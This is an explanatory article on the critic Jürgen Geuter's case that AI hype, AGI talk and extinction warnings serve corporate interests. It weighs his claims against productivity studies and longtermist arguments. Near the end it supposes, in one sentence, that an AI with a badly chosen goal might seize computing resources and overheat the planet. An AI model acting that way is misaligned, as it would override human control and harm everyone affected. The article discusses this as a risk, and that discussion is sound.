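# Jürgen Geuter (tante) on AI hype, longtermism and existential risk

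## Who is Jürgen Geuter, and where has he made his case?

Jürgen Geuter is a German computer scientist and technology critic who publishes under the name tante. Since 2024 his main subject has been artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and politicians promise that AI will solve humanity's problems, and some of the same companies warn that it could end humanity. Geuter argues that both the promise and the warning are more ideology than description, and that they serve particular interests while passing for neutral or inevitable. He has made this case in talks, a journal article, interviews and blog posts, mostly in German, to audiences including web developers, trade unionists and festival visitors.

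### Training and work

The Elevate festival's speaker page, *Jürgen Geuter / tante* (2024), says that Geuter has a diploma in computer science with a minor in philosophy and no remaining tie to academia. He has written for ZEIT Online, Spiegel Online, VICE's Motherboard, the IT news site Golem and Boundary2, among others. The page introduces him as a "de-evangelist and luddite". In the software business, an evangelist's job is to win outsiders over to a product. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Geuter uses their name as a compliment.

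In the slides for his Arbeitnehmerkammer talk in Bremen, *Die Ludditen hatten recht* (2026), Geuter describes his day job as research director at ART+COM Studios in Berlin, which designs and builds interactive and immersive installations. He examines new and old technologies there to find out whether anything interesting can come of them. He works with new technology, but he is neither a machine-learning researcher nor an economist. His claims about productivity and code quality rely on other people's studies and are only as reliable as those studies. His own contribution is his interpretation of how people in companies and ministries talk about technology.

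He applied the same reading to earlier technology trends. According to the introduction to an interview in the economics magazine Surplus, Geuter (2026), *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* ("AI means more work in the end"), he became known as a critic of blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, and of the metaverse, the virtual worlds in which people were supposed to meet and work. The introduction also describes him as an adviser to political parties and the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament.

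One such occasion was a public hearing on "Web 3.0 and the metaverse", held by the Bundestag's digital committee on 14 December 2022 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 24. Sitzung*, 2022). In the first of the questions it sent its experts, the committee asked what ideas lay behind Web 3.0, Web3 and the metaverse, and whether this was an internet to be prevented. Geuter (2022), in *Fragenkatalog Öffentliche Anhörung „Web 3.0 und Metaverse“*, began by objecting that the question mixed up very different things. The "semantic web" of 1999, for instance, was a project for standard data formats. His later writing on AI often starts the same way, by separating a technology from its label.

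### From Graz to Surplus, 2024 to 2026

On 1 March 2024, Geuter sat on the panel "AI vs. Democracy: Monsters, Monopolies, and Questions of Power" at Elevate, a festival of music, art and political debate in Graz, Austria. Creative Austria's *Elevate Festival 2024* (2024) describes a programme in which researchers, activists and journalists meet musicians and artists. Geuter appeared alongside the extremism researcher Julia Ebner and Tabea Glindemann of the feminist hacker collective Heart of Code to discuss what it would take to make AI safe for democracy. Re-Imagine Europe's *AI vs. Democracy Panel at Elevate 2024* (2024) calls him "Germany's most precise AI critic", but the phrase comes from an event announcement and carries little weight.

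Three months later, on 27 May, he gave a half-hour solo talk in English at re:publica in Berlin, which Leibniz-HBI (2025), in *re:publica 2025*, counts among Germany's most important digital conferences. In *Empty Innovation*, tante (2024) asked why a decade of heavily promoted technologies had left so little behind, and whether the present way of innovating takes societies where they need to go. The announcement ends with a wish to "move slow and fix stuff", which reverses Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things".

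In December 2024, Geuter built an article on the phrase "empty innovation" for PROKLA, a German journal of critical social science. *KI* (2024), whose full title raises the question of whether AI is an innovation that isn't one, runs to eight pages in an issue about AI as myth. The issue's central question, set out in the journal's *Editorial* (2024), is whether the promises and threat scenarios that ChatGPT revived mark a real break or the myth is already fading. Geuter answers that many organisations introduce AI because it counts as innovative, with no measurable improvement in the problem it is meant to solve.

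On 23 January 2025, Geuter criticised his own milieu, the free-software and open-internet movement, in a lecture hall at the Faculty of Informatics of TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. TU Wien CAIML's *Talk and discussion with tante/Jürgen Geuter* (2025) gives the format as an hour of talk and discussion. In *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* ("Don't believe everything you believe"), tante (2025) went through the movement's articles of faith: free licences, transparency, access, decentralisation and the global village. He wrote on one slide that transparency without power is bullshit and even harmful. He also asked which political values are built into people's mental tools, and whether those tools need rebuilding.

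Later in 2025 he was a guest on Working Draft, a German podcast for web developers. The episode, Revision 668, was about whether AI is a tool, hype or a risk in everyday work, and how much it changes what developers do.

Geuter gave the Bremen talk in January 2026, at an event on AI, work and shifts of power. The host was the Arbeitnehmerkammer, or Chamber of Employees, a public body with no close equivalent in most countries. Everyone who works in the state of Bremen belongs to it, and its *Leistungsbilanz 2025* lists the contribution from 2026 as 0.11 percent of gross pay. Geuter asked whom technical progress benefits, discussed examples from the power loom to the chatbot, and concluded that the Luddites had been right.

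Geuter's venues in spring 2026 ranged from a public debate to his own blog. Bielke (2026), in *Salon-Debatte*, announced a public evening on 6 May at the Forum Wissen in Göttingen, where Geuter was to discuss with a film director, a physicist and a professor of information analytics whether AI is an assistant or a competitor. That same spring, he published the blog essay "AI as a Fascist Artifact" for readers who already follow him. According to a critic's account, flyingpenguin's *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, the essay argues that AI is fascist by its nature, whoever deploys it.

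The Surplus interview appeared on 8 September 2026 and is aimed at business readers. The interviewer, Elena Winter, asked why German companies feel such pressure to adopt generative AI and how they might resist it. She opened by asking Geuter whether he was an optimist. He described a tattoo on his right forearm, a line from the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci: "Pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will". He said that societies already know a good deal about how to tackle the climate crisis or improve health care, but that many people do not like the answers.

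The emphasis of the argument shifts over these years. In the PROKLA article the main complaint is that AI achieves too little for what it costs. In Bremen it is that AI takes power away from employees, and the essay goes further still. The complaint about employees was not new, since the re:publica announcement had already mocked machines that make "your labour rights go poof".

The PROKLA article and the Bremen slides set out Geuter's reasoning most fully, and this account of his views relies mainly on them. The Vienna slides are mostly headings and show the outline of an argument more than its steps. The account of the fascism essay comes second-hand from an opponent. Neither the PROKLA article nor the Bremen slides use the word "longtermism". Geuter attacks both the promise of superhuman machines and the warnings about them. Other critics have challenged the moral philosophy behind some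 of those warnings, and their arguments should not be attributed to him.

### AGI, existential risk and longtermism

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that matches human abilities across the full range of intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about what would qualify. In the Arbeitnehmerkammer slides, Geuter starts with something close to the usual meaning, AI with abilities equal to human intelligence, then adds that AGI is also the assertion that a magical machine will solve practically every problem. Tests of a system's abilities are relevant to the first meaning, but the second needs different evidence because it is a claim about politics and human hopes. Someone could reject that claim entirely and still expect AGI in the ordinary sense within a few years.

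An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that kills tens of millions is a catastrophe, but it does not count as existential if humanity recovers. Heise's *Missing Link*, in the German technology press, explains that people who study existential risk tend to class climate change as a threat to civilisation rather than to humanity's existence, and an AI out of control as a threat to existence.

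Longtermism helps explain why anyone would rank dangers this way. Longtermists believe that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists believe it is the overriding one. On 30 April 2023, the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org published Menhard's *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with Émile P. Torres that gave German readers a hostile but detailed introduction to longtermism. Torres was then a doctoral candidate in Hanover and had once written for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that warns of dangers from AI.

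Torres traces the idea to effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its first organisation, founded in 2009, looked for the charities that save the most lives among the world's poor. Then some members read "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how many people might live if humanity survived and spread into space. If the aim is to help as many people as possible, and nearly all people will live in the future, then the far future seems to matter most.

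The reasoning relies on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can choose between a project that saves 100,000 people for certain and one that does nothing except lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. The value of the second project depends on how many future lives extinction would prevent, and Torres supplies several figures. The astronomer Carl Sagan assumed that humanity would last ten million years, like a typical mammal species, with a steady population and lives of a hundred years. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes, or 500 trillion people if about five billion are alive at any time. Bostrom's figures are far larger because they allow for settling space and for people simulated on computers.

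| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Sagan's future population on Earth | 500 trillion | 500 million |
| Biological humans across a supercluster of galaxies | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Digital people across the universe | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁵² |

If only people alive today count, the donor should save the 100,000. On Sagan's figure, the extinction project is worth 5,000 times as much, and on the last figure, comparisons with present needs become meaningless. Torres makes the same point with the 1.3 billion people living in multidimensional poverty. By this reasoning, a project that reaches 0.0001 percent of 10⁵⁸ future people is better than helping all of them.

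This argument works only if future lives count as much as present ones, a life that never begins counts as a loss, and the one-in-a-million figure is meaningful. A charity can count the children who survive malaria, but nobody can observe such a small change in the odds of extinction. Almost any guess above zero, when multiplied by 10⁵⁸ lives, leads to the same conclusion, so the evidence for the guess hardly matters, which should worry people who joined the movement for its use of evidence.

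Baumann (2019), in *Thoughts on longtermism*, finds the argument from numbers simplistic for another reason. A larger future also contains more agents who try to shape it, so each has less influence. This is an objection to most attempts to steer the distant future, but a weaker one to preventing extinction, which no later generation could reverse.

In *What we owe (to) the present*, Lundgren and Kudlek (2024) argue that strong longtermism, if taken seriously, makes it morally permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to harm people alive now for the sake of the far future. They conclude that the view needs to be weakened substantially. Torres likewise fears that, in practice, a believer who thinks utopia is near will feel entitled to remove anyone who stands in the way. Torres also objects that the theory treats people as containers for happiness, when happiness matters because it is good for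 people.

These points don't rule out extinction as a worry. The first row of the table doesn't depend on longtermism, and if the cut in risk is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, it comes to eight million expected lives saved. Anyone who thinks the danger from AI is that large, and that people can reduce it, has enough reason to act for the sake of people already born.

### Geuter among the German critics

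German critics approach these ideas from several directions, only some of which Geuter shares. UmBau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, criticizes longtermism as philosophy and grants at the outset that concern for future generations is intuitive. Heise follows Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in treating longtermism as the creed of a technology elite, but fairly notes that many effective altruists work on global health and poverty. Heise's history of effective altruism is less reliable. It credits transhumanists such as Bostrom with developing the movement, whereas Torres, a critic of the movement, starts with Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine.

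Geuter is closer to writers whose subject is power, and his fascism essay is similar to their work. At re:publica in May 2025, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and Aline Blankertz discussed superintelligence rhetoric as a danger to democracy in a session titled *Digital Fascism* (Mühlhoff, 2025). Mühlhoff returned a year later with a book on AI and the new fascism. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, published in the Berlin daily taz, Engeler (2026) called AI incompatible by design with free societies.

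Geuter also shares a suspicion of AI companies' motives that has since spread well beyond the left-wing press. In his 2024 PROKLA article, he found it absurd that the firms building ever larger systems are the ones stoking fear of humanity's subjugation. When AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Lagozinski (2026) reported in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* that experts doubted the companies were acting out of altruism.

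## What does he mean by calling AI an empty innovation, and does the evidence agree?

The PROKLA article depends on a distinction between invention and innovation. An invention is a new thing, such as a device or a way of organising work. Geuter takes his definition of innovation from a German business dictionary, which ties the word to technical, social and economic change. In his example, the assembly line was an invention, and the innovation was the upheaval it caused in how people worked and who held power over the process.

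By this standard, nobody can recognise an innovation on the day it goes on sale. Companies and ministries call themselves innovative anyway, an attitude Geuter sums up as "I innovate, therefore I am." Some of the results are only theatre, such as an afternoon of sticky notes that leads nowhere, which he considers fairly harmless. Empty innovation, which is more expensive, happens when many organisations adopt the same fashionable invention at about the same time, see no measurable improvement, and defend the purchase as innovative. He gives two earlier examples, the use of blockchains to run internal processes and the sudden enthusiasm, even among public authorities, for Scrum, a method by which software teams manage themselves.

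The definition is about what organisations do with a technology, so the same program can be an empty innovation in one office and a real one in another. Geuter accepts this, saying that AI is an empty innovation "in many places" and listing exceptions. The transformer, a design for language systems that Google researchers published in 2017, made automatic translation much better, and browsers now have translation built in, though he doubts that professional translators feel enriched. His other exceptions are image recognition, which lets people search their own photographs, and AI that can support certain steps in medical diagnosis.

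### Pattern machines and bullshit

Geuter thinks the empty cases multiply because people use "AI" for two different things. Organisations expect the AI of public talk, an increasingly autonomous machine with nearly human powers of thought, but buy a large statistical system that has extracted patterns from training data and can recognise or reproduce them. He traces the idea of the autonomous machine to the 1955 proposal that founded AI research as a discipline, which already described machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

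Geuter calls the output of LLMs bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. He compares an LLM to a smartphone keyboard, which computes the most probable next word from the words so far. There is no coherent thought behind the text, and nothing in the procedure checks it against the world. Some of the statements will be false, and the reader can't tell which.

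This is the basis of his case against the productivity promise. If nobody knows which parts of a text or program are wrong, someone has to check all of it, which can use up the time saved. He cites a test by Australia's financial regulator in which AI summaries were so poor that reviewing and reworking them took longer than writing a summary from scratch. Employees also lose out, because managers who believe AI speeds up the work allow less time for it.

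The keyboard comparison was already too simple in 2024. After training models to predict the next word, developers train them further, using human ratings among other methods, and the resulting models are much more useful than autocomplete. Frankfurt's point doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because a system can be right nearly all the time and still have been built without regard for truth. An employer's practical concern is how much work it takes to catch the errors. It takes little for a program with good automatic tests and a lot for a legal opinion, so Geuter's argument should hold for some kinds of work and fail for others.

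### Can a chatbot fix the staff shortage in care?

His most detailed example is care for the elderly and the sick. The sector lacks staff and money, and ministries and care providers are putting large sums into AI experiments to keep it running. Geuter replies that everyone knows bad working conditions drive staff out. Neither ChatGPT nor a robot with AI can feed or wash anyone. An underfunded system therefore spends a lot of its money on experiments that do little to solve the problem, while better working conditions have to wait. He says much the same about the climate.

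This explanation of why care workers leave is hard to dispute, but Geuter moves too quickly from what a chatbot can't do to the conclusion that it can't help. A carer's shift also includes paperwork, and a tool that halved the paperwork would free time for residents. That would be an innovation by his own standard if someone measured the time saved and the employer didn't use it up by assigning each carer more residents. The article gives no results from any care project, so the example helps explain the concept but is weak evidence that AI in care is an empty innovation.

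### Checking his studies

Geuter cites numbers for programming and office work. In the PROKLA article he writes that developers who use AI support have up to 41 percent more errors in their code. The figure comes from Uplevel, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and announced the result in a September 2024 press release (Lang 2024). Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?* compares 351 developers who had access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with 434 who did not, over the same three months of 2023 and 2024. The bug rate rose by 41 percent in the Copilot group, and the number of code changes developers submitted stayed about the same.

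The study recorded which developers had access to Copilot but couldn't record which of them used it. Access wasn't assigned at random, and Uplevel calls the results observational and "not causal". The figure is therefore weak support for Geuter's sentence, and better evidence from the same months points the other way on speed. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers on one complex task. Those with AI features finished about 21 percent faster, though the confidence interval was wide. Geuter doesn't mention this trial, but he could still say that quality suffered, because the trial measured time.

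The Bremen talk has newer and mostly better sources. It opens with a claim he wants to refute. According to his notes in the Arbeitnehmerkammer slides, OpenAI claimed in 2023 that 80 percent of jobs were 10 percent "exposed" and 19 percent of jobs were 50 percent exposed, meaning that AI could automate them away. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind these figures, defines exposure differently. A task counts as exposed if access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at the same quality. By design, the measure doesn't distinguish between people who would then do more and people who would lose their jobs. The paper also doesn't predict when any of this might happen, and the headline figures include software that nobody had yet built. Counting only the language and code abilities that existed at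 the time, human raters judged that just 3 percent of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed.

So Geuter argues against a stronger claim than the one OpenAI's researchers made. He describes the study more accurately when he adds that it is "only a productivity story", because it measures only potential time savings.

Geuter's main evidence that the promised gains have failed to arrive is a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The two economists surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including software development, teaching and accounting, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how chatbot users and non-users fared before and after ChatGPT appeared. Geuter correctly quotes their summary that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation,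 and that effects above 1 percent are ruled out. The summary is a little imprecise, because the 1 percent limit applies to the average across all occupations. For single occupations, the data generally rule out only changes above about 6 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that pay is a poor measure of productivity. Users in the same study reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours, and the economists estimate that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their wages. The gain is modest, and employees receive almost none of it. This fits the claim that there is no gain less well than it fits Geuter's later argument about who benefits.

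He also tells his audience that 95 percent of the firms in a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw no return on AI. This is the most widely repeated figure and the least trustworthy. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the researchers reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) counts a custom-built tool as a success if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. It reports that 60 percent of organisations evaluated such tools, 20 percent tried one in a pilot and 5 percent put one into regular use. By these figures, most of the 95 percent never ran a pilot, and one in four of the organisations that did went on to regular use. Elsewhere the report gives the 5 percent as a share of pilots, which would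 be a much lower success rate. It also recommends the research group's own framework as part of the solution.

Fortune (2025) reported from the same study that workers at more than 90 percent of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without telling the IT department. Whatever they gained would not appear in a company's financial records. Geuter's aside that the successful 5 percent were mostly sending spam is also unfair. Automated sales outreach was among the successful uses, but the largest savings, 2 to 10 million dollars a year, came from ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. His point about care holds up better, since the study found documentation pilots in health care but little deeper change.

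The best study in the talk is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI.

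Geuter reports this result accurately, and it is good evidence for his concern that people can feel productive while losing time. But Becker and colleagues cautioned that it doesn't imply that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't speed up developers in this one.

### Where productivity stands at the end of 2026

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the numbers in February 2026, a month after the Bremen talk. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones.

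| Developers | Period of the tools | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers | from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because the experiment missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, although METR had also lowered the rate from 150 to 50 dollars an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. The 19 percent slowdown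 describes AI coding with tools that developers have since replaced.

By autumn, research had moved from single tasks to whole laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up work at the company that makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to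 take much of the assessment on trust.

Even the low end is a measurable improvement in the work the tool was meant for, so AI at Anthropic is not an empty innovation in Geuter's sense. But Anthropic is close to the best case for these tools, since its staff build them and many of the tasks have clear right answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models in this area are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

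Little of this shows in the economy as a whole. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a revised version of Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, cites research by Yotzov and colleagues, who found that firms widely use generative AI but perceive little effect on employment or productivity. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next ten years. Geuter's position has not changed. According to the introduction to the Surplus interview in September, he considers it an economic misunderstanding to assume that AI always brings gains in productivity and efficiency. He is plainly right, since the claim is only that AI does not always bring such gains.

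The labour market evidence is similar. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds no significant change in US employment or unemployment where exposure to AI rose most. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds higher earnings in exposed occupations and hardly any effect on unemployment. However, it also cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by around 6 percent from late 2022 to mid-2025.

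The weak total could mean that the innovation is empty, or only that it is young. In Bremen, Geuter quoted the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and added that nothing had changed since. That is wrong for the United States, where productivity growth picked up for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and economists attribute a good part of the increase to computers.

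In their revised study, Humlum and Vestergaard cite the same remark to suggest the opposite. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they still find no effect on pay or hours, and they rule out average effects above 2 percent. But workers had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output, and the earnings of the few who moved to a different occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. The economists compare this to a J-curve, in which a new technology first costs money for training and reorganisation and brings gains later.

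Geuter's own historical example supports them. He told the Bremen audience that power looms took a long time to raise productivity, because factories first had to rebuild every process around them. An observer who judged the loom by its early results would have called it an empty innovation. This doesn't prove that AI will follow the same path, and the Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents had reached most offices. But an organisation that buys AI today can't count the J-curve as a result, and it still owes its staff and funders the measurement that Geuter asks for.

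### Can data from the past yield something new?

Near the end of the PROKLA article, Geuter asks how anyone is supposed to find new solutions in the data of the past. He returned to this question in Bremen, using a discredited paper by an MIT doctoral student as a cautionary example. The paper reported that scientists with an AI assistant discovered 44 percent more new materials, which for a while seemed to show that critics had underestimated the models. MIT later said it had no confidence in the data.

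Some evidence on this question came from mathematics within months. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also made progress on the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size at once. It arranged 593 in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record.

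Two months later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The jury already had solutions, so their answers added nothing to mathematics, but the problems were new to the models.

Geuter was right that these models learned from the data of the past, as mathematicians do, but it doesn't follow that the models can't produce anything new. The charge of bullshit also carries little weight against AlphaEvolve, because automatic tests throw out programs that don't work. It hardly matters there whether the model has any regard for truth, but care homes and ministries have no comparable tests.

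Geuter could reply that a faster way to multiply is an invention, and becomes an innovation only when it changes how people work. His distinction between the two still holds, but the mathematics contradicts the limit he placed on what the machines can produce.

### The objection from other critics of AI

Some people who share Geuter's politics think this line of criticism has the wrong target. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't do, or won't be able to do soon. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim, and they argue that if all the hype disappeared, hardly any problems would disappear with it. They agree that hype exists, and they admire many of the critics who expose it.

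Blix and Glimmer's economic argument starts from the word "replaceable". A company that says AI will soon do its employees' work may be advertising to investors, but the employees hear a threat. That threat can push down wages even if the machine does worse work, as long as it is cheap enough that a buyer might accept the drop in quality. Blix and Glimmer compare this to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which came to dominate their markets although much of it soon falls apart.

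This exposes a weakness in the PROKLA article, where Geuter asks what employers could gain from paying a lot of money for worse work and expects the answer to be nothing. They could gain what fast fashion companies do. If customers accept lower quality and less skilled staff can produce it for lower pay, the purchase makes sense for the employer even though the work gets worse. Geuter's definition depends on whether an invention improves the problem it is supposed to solve, but the buyer may have a different problem in mind from the official one.

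He was aware of this. In the article he asks whose real problem the machine solves, and he notes that employees may end up with less time for the same work. By the time of the Bremen talk he had adopted most of the objection, arguing that employers can use the story of all-powerful AI against their staff whether or not it is true. He still added that none of it even pays, which is hard to reconcile with that argument, because if the threat does hold down wages, AI is paying off for employers.

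Evidence that it does so is thin as well. In the Danish data, the estimated effects on wages centre on zero, even at workplaces that encourage chatbots and train people to use them. Young workers did lose ground in exposed occupations, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss a threat that affects all workers at once, because the same headlines can discourage an employee at a firm without chatbots from asking for a raise.

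## Why does he treat AGI and existential risk as ideology, and how do safety-minded writers answer?

If today's AI systems are only pattern machines, as Geuter believes, it is puzzling that so many people expect them to save or destroy the world. He explains this in two texts. The PROKLA article deals with the fear that AI will subjugate humanity, and the Bremen talk deals with AGI. Together they give an argument with five premises:

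1. The companies that build ever larger AI systems are also the ones that do most to stoke the fear of subjugation, which Geuter calls absurd in the PROKLA article.
2. Most prophets of doom and most prophets of salvation agree that AI is the greatest innovation in decades, if not longer. He makes this point in the same passage.
3. AI serves as a future "meta-innovation" that allows people not to act today. This, too, is from PROKLA.
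4. AGI is the assertion that a magical machine will solve practically every problem, and that everyone's task now is to prepare for it. He said this in Bremen, according to his notes in the Arbeitnehmerkammer slides.
5. Visions of the future dominate what people do in the present. In Bremen he quoted the historian David Noble on this.

Geuter's premises would imply that talk of AGI and extinction is ideology, because it serves the companies while passing for a neutral forecast. That conclusion is partly a reconstruction. The PROKLA article refers to myth and promises of salvation but doesn't use the word "ideology". In Bremen he did call AI an ideological project, a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Ali Alkhatib, but the slides contain nothing about extinction.

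His main example of AI as an excuse for inaction is climate policy. By his account, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told a panel in October 2024 that AI's demand for energy is practically unlimited, that the world will miss its climate targets anyway, and that people should bet on AI solving all problems one day. Geuter points out that new data centres are making some of those problems worse. He replies that people have known for decades that they need to rebuild the energy system and use less energy. He adds that Microsoft gave up its 2030 climate goal for AI. That is too strong, since according to the headline of the Bloomberg report he cites, Microsoft's AI push only puts the goal in danger.

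Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made a similar argument to Schmidt's. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, quotes him as saying that AI will need a lot of energy but that the benefits for the climate alone will far outweigh that. The paper was published in September 2025 by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how algorithms affect people. Hassabis may be right, but governments have to decide on power plants long before anyone can check his forecast, and in the meantime it is a convenient reason to wait.

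### From Noble to longtermism

In *Progress Without People* (1993), Noble called technological progress "the domination of the present by the future". Geuter explained to his audience that people feel they must do everything today to make some technical vision come true. Noble thought the Luddites were perhaps the last people in the West to see technology in the present tense. They judged a machine by what its owners were doing with it at the time.

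Neither of Geuter's texts names longtermism, so applying them to it is an inference, but a plausible one. Strong longtermists openly hold that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns, so they could accept Noble's accusation as a fair description of their ethics. Schmidt's bet also has a close longtermist parallel. Müller and Spielkamp quote the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who call it a "tempting plan" to make sure a superintelligent AI shares human goals and then rely on it to solve our other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes sense in many cases, but they warn that some challenges will arrive before such an AI can help, so they don't treat it as a general excuse for waiting.

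The inference fails for people who mainly want to prevent extinction. Noble and Geuter object to sacrificing the present to build a technology, but someone who fears that technology may want nobody to build it. This fear doesn't depend on longtermism. Lundgren and Kudlek also make this point, according to *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

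### Do the companies' motives discredit the warning?

Geuter's suspicion of the companies was common in the German press by autumn 2026. In September, Schmollack (2026) suspected in the taz article *Panikmache der KI-Firmen* that the extinction warnings reflected a marketing strategy more than a real danger. It appeared on the same day that Lagozinski reported experts' doubts about the companies' call to slow down. In October, Sander (2026), in *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*, called the claim that AI could wipe out humanity ridiculous and said the actual threat was far more immediate.

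It seems odd for a company to advertise its product as deadly, or to ask for rules that would restrict it, but Müller and Spielkamp offer an explanation. They argue that profits are safe if AI remains controllable, and that nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. A company can therefore present itself as responsible by worrying about extinction, at no cost to its investors. This overlooks the possibility that legislators will believe the warning and restrict the product.

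Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make that objection in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They consider fearmongering a risky strategy for a company, and note that tobacco and energy firms usually downplayed their risks. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this group is not neutral either.

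Even a proven motive would settle less than Geuter's readers might think. A company that sells burglar alarms will warn of burglars in every neighbourhood, safe or not, so its warning is poor evidence either way. Anyone who wants to know whether there are burglars needs other evidence.

No safety-minded writer appears to have answered Geuter by name. The closest German reply comes from Karl von Wendt, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes novels as Karl Olsberg. It predates the PROKLA article and concerns columnist Sascha Lobo's argument that AI companies benefit when people worry about speculative future risks instead of present ones. In Heil and von Wendt's interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), von Wendt says he understands why people distrust Elon Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman, since they may be speaking out of commercial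 calculation or self-importance and are themselves doing everything to create the danger.

But von Wendt points out that more than 200 well-known scientists signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected researchers in the field. Hinton had just left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Lobo called such people "useful idiots", which von Wendt finds arrogant. Von Wendt would rather the public discussed the arguments than guessed at motives.

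This doesn't refute Geuter's sentence, because he says only that the companies stoke the fear more than others do. But while the companies' interests may explain why the warning is so prominent, they can't explain why people with nothing to sell agree with it.

Von Wendt is also an exception to the claim that the prophets of doom and salvation share a faith. He thinks AI could be immensely powerful, but he doesn't want general AI at all. He would halt its development, at least until people know how to control it, and put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Like Geuter, he worries about data centres, although Geuter would say that companies have already started covering the world with them. Von Wendt's concern is that an AI with a badly chosen goal might do so and overheat the planet, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more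 computing power.

### Could an AI escape control without being magical?

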